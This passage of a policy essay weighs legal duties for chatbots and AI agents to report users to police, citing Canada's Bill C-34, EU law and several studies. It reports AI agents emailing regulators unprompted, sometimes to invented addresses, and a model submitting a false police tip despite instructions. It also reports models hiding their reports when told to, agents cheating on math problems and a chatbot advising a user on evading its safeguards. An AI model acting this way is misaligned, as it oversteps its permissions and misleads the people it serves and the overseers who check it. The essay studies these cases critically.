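| 1 in 10 million | 50 | 64% |
| 1 in 1 million | 500 | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 | under 2% |

The cost rule could favor reporting even in the last row, where the police would visit more than 50 innocent people for every real plan, a ratio most people would find alarming. If an attack does 10,000 times as much harm as a needless police visit, and visits prevent one in ten planned attacks, reporting does more good than harm whenever the chance of a real plan exceeds about 0.1%. The average chance among referrals in the last row is well above that.

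Rarity alone therefore doesn't settle whether there should be a duty to report. Opponents need to show that mistaken reports do more damage than a needless police visit seems to, or that a duty would make the warnings disappear.

Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, warns in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that a low standard could expose users to police investigations "or worse". He adds that if chatbots had to report, the same reasoning would apply to emails, text messages and stored documents, which is nearly everything people write. Police visits are also riskier for some people than for others. Armed officers who arrive at the home of a frightened or mentally ill person, expecting a future killer, could cause a death when the report was meant to prevent one.

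The second point, that users would stop confiding, has some support from Edwards's disputable finding on therapists' duty to warn, but the analogy with chatbots is imperfect. A patient who avoids a therapist loses someone who might have talked him out of violence. If Follman's account is right, ChatGPT was giving Van Rootselaar advice on getting around its safeguards, so she would have lost nothing useful by not confiding in it. As chatbots get better at calming violent users, a reporting duty could do more harm by driving those users away. Al-Sibai reports that OpenAI's 2025 announcement made people angry, but that is weak evidence that they changed what they typed.

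Geist also objects that a duty would encourage surveillance by companies, and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy says it would require companies to monitor and disclose private conversations on a very large scale. That is true of a duty to search, but a duty to report what reviewers have already found would not by itself add any scanning. OpenAI was scanning before anyone proposed a law. A penalty for not reporting could still lead a company to scan more or to stop scanning, as the CSAM law can.

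Reports about violence are also harder to evaluate than CSAM reports because they involve a prediction. A reviewer can compare a picture with the law, and that judgment is right or wrong when it is made. A reviewer who refers a user for planning an attack is predicting what the user will do. If the police visit and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the visit prevented it or the user was only venting. The system's measured accuracy would be too low if all these cases were counted as false positives and too high if they were all counted as successes.

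The argument over Tumbler Ridge has gone on for most of a year without a count of the accounts that OpenAI closed for violent content but did not report to the police. OpenAI could publish that count for 2025, and investigators could check how many of the owners later committed violent crimes. If OpenAI closed 20,000 such accounts and two of the owners later attacked someone, reporting them all would have meant 10,000 reports for each attacker. If it closed 200, reporting them all would have meant 100 reports for each attacker, and the old reporting threshold would look indefensible.

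Canadian officials reportedly discussed an arrangement with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that might reduce mistaken police visits. According to CIPPIC, an internet law clinic at the University of Ottawa, Canadian experts would assess whether flagged conversations should go to the police. The experts could recognize that a user is writing a novel, or arrange for a counselor to call when a police visit would do harm. But more strangers would read private conversations, most of them presumably by people who were never going to hurt anyone.

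### Canada's Bill C-34

British Columbia wanted a law requiring AI companies to report violent content to the police. The federal government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, on 10 June 2026 without this requirement (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). Geist (2026) recalls that a 2021 Canadian proposal for proactive monitoring and mandatory rapid reports to the police drew widespread criticism, partly because it risked encouraging over-reporting.

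The bill combines three milder measures, according to Geist's *Everything All At Once* (2026). A company must publish the criteria and processes, "if any", that it uses to decide whether to notify the police of content suggesting a risk of death or serious injury, along with the number and circumstances of its notifications. After five years, a review must recommend whether to create a duty to notify. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to harm themselves, the chatbot must immediately break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.

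Geist calls the duty to interrupt the direct legislative answer to Tumbler Ridge. A low threshold is sensible for this duty because a chatbot that mistakes a crime writer for a killer and offers a helpline number wastes only a minute of the writer's time. Administrative penalties can reach the greater of C$10 million and 3% of global revenue, and fines for prosecuted offenses the greater of C$20 million and 5%, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026). Companies will therefore probably set their software to interrupt far too often, but this will only annoy most users.

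The interruptions could still push companies to notify the police. Each one creates a record that the software detected a possible threat, which a victim's lawyer could use after an attack. An Epoch Times article republished by a Canadian civil liberties group argues that the bill's unclear obligations and large fines will lead companies to disclose more conversations to the police. The bill does not penalize a company for failing to notify the police, so the fines create less pressure than the article implies, but lawsuits like British Columbia's could add to it.

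Publishing the number of notifications would be a real improvement, and the requirement would apply to more companies than OpenAI. The bill covers any chatbot capable of simulating a sustained human relationship, which Geist thinks would include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. But a count alone would not reward accuracy. Companies will look negligent after the next attack if their count is low, and like informers the rest of the time if it is high. The bill would be more useful if it also required companies to publish how the police assessed the notifications.

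The details would fall to a new Digital Safety Commission, which could issue guidance on when services should contact the police, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers. Companies could also defend themselves by showing due diligence. That defense would matter a great deal if the guidance became binding, because a company that misjudged one user could argue that its procedure was sound. Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, says Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, told her that the federal government prefers guidelines. The Government of British Columbia (2026) says it will keep pressing for a national reporting threshold.

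As of 5 December, the bill was still in committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Miller says he is open to changes, but the government has a majority and can reject any it dislikes. The hearings have focused on a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and on the definition of hate speech. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association has warned that platforms could suppress lawful expression to avoid fines, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*.

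### American states and the European Union

American states have moved in a similar direction to Bill C-34. Geist compares the bill's chatbot duties to California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions. Sookman lists features that the state chatbot laws share, including intervention when a user talks of self-harm and accountability for foreseeable harm. The list does not include a duty to call the police.

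The European Union's Digital Services Act may already impose such a duty. It requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities once it knows of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including a crime that is likely to happen. The threat need not be imminent. Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is unsettled. OpenAI publishes annual reports under the Act, which suggests it accepts that the Act covers some of its services, but this doesn't settle whether private chats are covered.

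If the rule applies to AI chat services, OpenAI's published standard sets a higher bar for reporting than European law allows, and the company should be reporting some users in Europe whom it would not report elsewhere. British banks also apply the low test of "suspicion".

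## Giving AI agents a duty to report

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as an email account or a file system, to carry out a task. A chatbot reads what its user types, but an agent may also read messages other people sent the user and other files in the same folder. An agent sorting a year of invoices may find one that looks like a bribe. A law could require the agent itself to contact an authority, or it could put the duty on the agent's operator, the company that runs it.

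Operators already report some users. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Anthropic's model Claude about violent ideas. If the duty fell on the agent, it could file a report without any employee seeing it.

Agents also read messages from people who never chose to use them. If a man admits tax fraud in an email to his sister, and her agent reads it while summarizing her inbox, the agent's report would name him. He would have no account with the operator and no way to learn of the report or appeal it.

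### Whose knowledge counts

US law requires providers to report CSAM only once they have actual knowledge of it, and courts have barely begun to decide what counts as actual knowledge when only software has examined a file. If that software is an AI agent, the knowledge could be attributed to the user, the operator or the developer who trained the model.

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, usually treats what an employee learns at work as known to the employer. If the same rule covered a personal AI agent, whatever the agent learned would count as known to its user, who in the worst cases is the offender. The rule probably doesn't apply. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not legally agents under the common law, though some scholars would treat a computer like a human agent when people use it like one. *Using Agency Law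 to Tame AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law as a list of harms to avoid and expresses doubt that courts should apply it directly.

A legislature would therefore have to decide whether a model's inferences count as the operator's knowledge. If they did, every document the agent read could trigger the duty. The agent's own notes would add to the operator's risk, because a classifier produces a score such as 0.6, but an agent may write "this payment looks like a kickback" in its working log. A lawyer could read that sentence to a jury as evidence of knowledge, even if the same model would write the opposite on a second attempt. An operator worried about liability could report every such sentence, delete the logs, or train the model not to comment on wrongdoing. That training would also deprive honest users of warnings they would want.

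The legislature could instead say that knowledge begins when an employee reads the agent's note. An operator could then avoid the duty by never reading the notes, much as a service can avoid the CSAM duty by never searching. Requiring employees to read them would bring back the risk that courts treat the company as the government's agent. The risk would be greatest if the law also made the AI agent look through files it didn't need for the user's task.

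### What agents do without a duty

Some agents report people without being asked. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report released with the model in May 2025, describes a test at a simulated drug company. Claude's system prompt, its standing instructions, included the instruction to "act boldly in service of your values". A simulated user asked a loosely related question. Claude found documents in which executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events from a drug trial, and before the user could intervene, it emailed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and copied the financial regulator and a news outlet.

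Anthropic also ran a classifier over 414 test conversations to find surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly prompted. It found 58 for Opus 4, 45 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. Many of these conversations put the model in strange or tempting situations, so the 14% rate for Opus 4 does not apply to ordinary use.

The developer Theo Browne then built SnitchBench to try similar scenarios on other models. *How often do LLMs snitch?* (Willison, 2025) reports that the models contacted the government 77.8% of the time when they had email and were told to act boldly. Opus 4 did so every time, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so in just over a quarter of runs. When Willison repeated the test with four incriminating documents, Opus 4 wrote to the FDA, while o4-mini wrote only to the company's compliance chief and general counsel. Opus 4 reported at least 102 serious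 adverse events and 12 deaths, but o4-mini reported 85 and 7. The documents may contain several tallies, but an official who received both emails wouldn't know which figures to believe.

Willison thinks the results come mostly from the instruction to act boldly, since the models did roughly what it told them. That is a good reason not to expect the same behavior from an ordinary office assistant. But *What can be learned from scary demos?* points out that even a very odd test can show that a user who wanted the behavior could get it. This matters here because a legal duty to report would, in effect, put the instruction in every agent's prompt.

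Jeong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *AI Snitches Get Glitches*, ran a larger test with a milder prompt. They generated 303 fictional workplace cases with something to report and 27 with nothing, each with ten documents and a contact list, and asked an agent to summarize the documents. The agent could send email. Its instructions told it to work according to its values but did not mention reporting. Each reportable case fell into one of these groups:

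- public risks, such as a company hiding battery fires;
- organizational problems, such as an employee pasting a password into an AI tool;
- personal matters, such as job hunting, errands or political activity.

Six of the ten models reported some users. Four of them did so rarely, but GLM 5.1 reported in more than 35% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in more than 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to a government address about the employee in 61% of the runs on personal matters, most of which involved lawful private activity. In 36% of those runs, it reported the employer to the government for monitoring the employee. Some of its emails went to plausible-looking official addresses that were not on the contact list.

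Jeong and colleagues also ran four models on other tests of public risks. The table shows how often the agent emailed a government agency.

| Model | Their own scenarios | WhistleBench | SnitchBench | Emails based on the Enron archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| GLM 5.1 | 20% | 83% | 6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 52% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.5% | 20% | 89% | 14% |

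The paper concludes that the models behave consistently across the tests. That is fair for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the other three range from almost never reporting to reporting most of the time, depending on the test. Someone who tested Sonnet 4.6 only on the Enron emails would think it never reports anyone.

Changing the prompt had an even larger effect. For less than $12, Jeong and colleagues had another model rewrite the system prompt to encourage reporting. Nine of the ten models then reported in 75% to 97% of scenarios, and they sent far fewer reports to the wrong recipient. On the innocent scenarios, most models reported nobody, and the rest reported in fewer than 10%. These low rates are limited evidence of accuracy because there were only 27 innocent scenarios, so a model that reported nobody could still have a true error rate of about 10%, and because the researchers had used the same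 scenarios to develop the prompt.

Newer models may be more restrained. Jeong and colleagues note that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 shows high refusal rates on a mix of tasks that includes surveillance. But refusing to spy for someone is different from volunteering a report, and a model trained to refuse surveillance might also refuse to carry out a legal duty.

An AI agent has already sent the police a false tip, although it was not reacting to anything it had found in a user's files. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Its instructions banned creating accounts, entering personal data and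 submitting "anything destructive", according to AFP, quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). The website's records marked the tip as spam, and the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them almost twelve weeks later. The spam label was correct in this case, but a true tip from an agent might also have been marked as spam.

### Ten million tasks a day

Agents do so many tasks that even a 1% error rate would be far too high. Suppose an operator's agents complete 10 million tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 involves a case the law requires them to report. The agents catch 95% of these cases and wrongly flag 0.1% of the other tasks. Each day they file 95 correct reports and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the reports are correct.

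The next table changes one of these invented inputs at a time.

| Change | Real cases reported | Innocent tasks reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| The agents catch every real case | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| They wrongly flag 1 innocent task in 10,000 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| They wrongly flag 1 innocent task in 100,000 | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| One task in 1,000 involves a real case | 9,500 | 9,990 | 49% |
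| One task in a million involves a real case | about 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

Catching a larger share of real cases barely improves the accuracy of reports, while a hundredfold cut in false flags makes about half of the reports correct. A hundredfold increase in the number of real cases does the same. A law that covered every padded expense claim would therefore look more accurate than one that covered only grave crimes, but it would overwhelm the police with trivial cases.

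Over a year, the original system would file about 3.65 million false reports, roughly three quarters as many as the suspicious activity reports that American financial firms file. If a million people each gave their agents ten tasks a day and the errors fell at random, about 97% of innocent users would have at least one false report against them within a year. At one error in 100,000 tasks, the share would be about 4%, or 36,000 people. In practice, errors would be concentrated among people whose work resembles wrongdoing, such as defense lawyers and crime novelists.

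Under the cost rule, filing all these reports does more good than harm only if missing a real case is over 100 times as bad as making a false report. That is plausible for a planned murder but not for a padded expense claim.

### How an agent differs from a human reporter

The surveys of doctors suggest that human reporters make different mistakes from one another, but a model repeats the same ones. If a payroll company sends 200,000 businesses the same clumsily worded notice, and one widely used model misclassifies it as evidence of wage theft, the model could file 200,000 false reports in a morning. The developer could also correct the error in every copy of the model at once, which is impossible with 200,000 people.

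A new version of a model can suddenly change the reporting threshold. In Jeong and colleagues' scenarios about public risks, Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed a government agency in 1.5% of runs, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 69%. A business's assistant might start writing to regulators after an upgrade, even if the business changed none of its own policies.

Planted evidence could also trigger false reports. The Anthropic test and SnitchBench showed this unintentionally, because their drug trials were fictional and the models tried to alert the FDA based on forged documents. A dismissed employee could email a fake memo to a director whose agent reads the inbox. The agent might then report the company from the director's account, so the message would look like a tip from an insider. People fall for forgeries too, but a colleague who had attended a meeting described in the memo would be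 harder to fool.

Even genuine documents can mislead an agent that doesn't know what people have said or done elsewhere. In one scenario from Jeong and colleagues, a battery company has an internal memo concluding that it must report fires to the regulator, a list of the evidence still missing from its filing, and a deadline. A manager also asks an AI assistant to help him avoid the words "fire" and "recall". The company could be preparing an honest filing or a cover-up, and the people involved would know which, but an agent that emailed the regulator would be guessing. An agent reading a compliance officer's inbox would face the same problem every day, because the inbox is full of evidence of wrongdoing that the officer is already dealing with.

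Anthropic gave a similar warning in 2025. It called this kind of intervention "perhaps appropriate in principle", but said it could misfire if users gave the agent incomplete or misleading information.

The last difference is that a doctor has met the family they report, while a developer sets a model's reporting threshold once for millions of users it will never meet. If the law punished only missed reports, the developer would have the same reason to over-report as the banks in the "crying wolf" model.

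### Refusing, warning and reporting

The leading developers tell their models not to report people on their own initiative. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values the company wants its models to have, asks Claude to more or less rule out unauthorized whistleblowing for now. Anthropic accepts that outside reporting of severe misconduct could be right in principle once other options have run out. But it thinks Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough, mistakes could be serious, and society isn't prepared for such reports.

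In its Model Spec, the rules for its models' behavior, OpenAI (2025) similarly tells them to stay within bounds and control the side effects of their actions. It lists acting as an enforcer of laws or morality among the goals a model should not pursue. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents have to fill in details their instructions leave out, so controlling side effects matters most when nobody has said what to do.

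These rules are sensible, but the companies can change them at any time. They also don't guarantee how AI agents will behave, and Anthropic says that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

Another proposal would require refusal instead. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates an argument by O'Keefe and others that AI agents should refuse illegal acts even when those acts would benefit the people they work for. Agency law assumes human agents are responsible for their own crimes, which stops employers from profiting by having someone else break the law. An AI agent that obeyed every instruction would remove that check.

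A duty to refuse is much safer than a duty to report because its mistakes do less harm. If the agents in the example wrongly refused 10,000 innocent tasks a day, 10,000 people would be annoyed and do the work some other way. But an agent that follows the law would also have to obey any law that required it to report, so the proposal doesn't settle whether legislators should pass such a law.

Loyalty to the user is a reason not to give AI agents a duty to report. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer science has paid too little attention to loyalty and to the third parties who deal with an agent. Someone who expects an assistant to inform on them will keep records from it, including records that would have led it to give a useful warning. Users also dislike the idea. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior* covered the anger over a statement that the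 model would "contact the press, contact regulators" if it thought someone was doing something egregiously immoral.

The best argument for a duty to report concerns businesses without staff. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who hires a team of AI agents in place of employees and lets them work without human oversight. It adds that he may be hard to hold legally liable for what they do. In an ordinary company, large frauds usually depend on the silence of accountants and assistants, any of whom might call a regulator. The founder's company has no such people. If its agents refuse to commit fraud but don't report it, he can replace them with a model that will commit it.

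This shows a gap, but instead of making agents report, a law could require a company run by agents to keep the agents' logs and let inspectors read them. The regulator would then have the evidence without relying on a model's decision to accuse someone.

Starting with reports about other agents would do less harm, because a mistaken report need not accuse a person. Two hotlines for such reports opened in September 2026, the month *Got a rogue AI?* (Euronews, 2026) reported on the idea. One came from Ryan Greenblatt of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. According to *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного* (Сизов, 2026), it works even for agents that can only fetch web pages, because they can put their message in the address they request. The other accepts reports from people too. An agent could leak a user's private data through the same channel, so an operator would have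 to check what the messages contain.

Сизов also describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems. One found a loophole, cheating spread, and the group "solved" 34 extremely hard problems in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents opposed the cheating, checked the fake proofs and complained to the organizers. Some used the platform's bug-reporting tool when they couldn't get support. These agents could check whether a proof was false, which is much easier than judging whether an invoice hides a bribe.

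### Designing a duty

If a legislature still wanted agents' findings to reach the authorities, it could put several steps between the flag and the report. Using guessed rates, the next table applies three of them in turn to the 95 real cases and 10,000 innocent tasks that the agents flag each day. It assumes that asking the user clears 80% of the innocent flags and, because some offenders lie well, 20% of the real ones. A reviewer then forwards 90% of the remaining real cases and 10% of the remaining innocent ones. Finally, limiting reports to offenses that can be recognized with little context keeps half of the real cases still left and a tenth of the innocent ones.

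| Steps in place | Real cases reported | Innocent tasks reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Ask the user | 76 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Ask the user, then review | 68 | 200 | 25% |
| Ask, review and limit to listed offenses | 34 | 20 | 63% |

The improvement is enormous for innocent people, but almost two thirds of the real cases that the agents noticed never reach the police.

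An agent that suspects wrongdoing should first tell its principal, the person or business it works for. Asking for an explanation takes little time, and a novelist or lawyer can clear up the mistake in a sentence. In a company, the agent should ask someone other than the suspect, as o4-mini did when it wrote to the compliance chief. But the question also warns a guilty user, who may destroy evidence. In the Anthropic test, executives planned to destroy the trial data within days. The operator could reduce the damage by preserving a copy before the agent asks, but the agent should skip the question when someone's life is in immediate danger.

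**A person should review each flag before any outside report.** At five minutes a flag, reviewing all 10,095 would take about 105 full-time employees. If the agent first asks users for an explanation, about 22 would be enough, and strangers would read far fewer private documents. The reviewer should see the user's explanation along with the documents, since the agent lacked context.

A reporting law should list the offenses it covers, but a shorter list doesn't by itself make reports more accurate. If a law covers a tenth as many offenses, real cases and false flags may both fall by 90%, leaving precision (the share of flags that are correct) unchanged. Precision improves only if the listed offenses are easier to recognize than those left out. Legislators tend to list the gravest crimes, and some of those, such as a planned killing, are among the hardest to recognize from a few documents.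 A known abuse image is both grave and easy to recognize. Bribery is hard to recognize because the same payment can be a lawful fee.

American law gives immunity for a CSAM report even if the company was negligent. An agent law could protect only careful reports, giving immunity only if an employee had read the evidence and the report stated which model raised the flag, what it had seen and what the user said in reply. The law should also require the operator to send reports to a fixed official address, since Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes made up an address. An email service might stop scanning because of conditions like these. An agent's operator has less freedom to do that, because the agent has to read to do its job, but the operator could still train the model to ignore anything it would have to report.

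A duty to report should come with **notice and appeals**, which are easier to provide here than with CSAM because most of the evidence is legal to possess. The accused person and an outside reviewer could both see the invoice. People who aren't customers, such as the brother who wrote the email, must also have the right to appeal.

Secrecy during an investigation is harder to arrange. Jeong and colleagues asked four models whether they had contacted anyone, and all four answered truthfully every time. After the researchers added an instruction to hide reports, the models admitted fewer than 10% of them. A law should forbid operators to give that instruction. But if an agent normally answers "no" and declines to answer only during an investigation, its refusal reveals the investigation. The simplest solution is for the agent never to answer the question and for the operator to give written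 notice once the police allow it.

An operator should publish error rates for each version of its model, since an upgrade can change them. Unlike police outcomes, many of these errors can be found before they harm anyone, because a developer can run the agent on innocent tasks and count the reports. To show with 95% confidence that the agent wrongly flags fewer than one task in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 innocent tasks with no flags. For one in 100,000, it needs about 300,000.

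Jeong and colleagues spent about $275 to generate 330 scenarios and $600 to evaluate ten models on them. At those prices, 300,000 innocent scenarios would cost about $250,000 to generate, and testing one model on them would probably cost less than $20,000. A large developer could easily afford such a test for every release. Invented mailboxes are probably tidier than real ones, so the test would understate the true error rate, but a model that failed it would still not be ready to report anyone.
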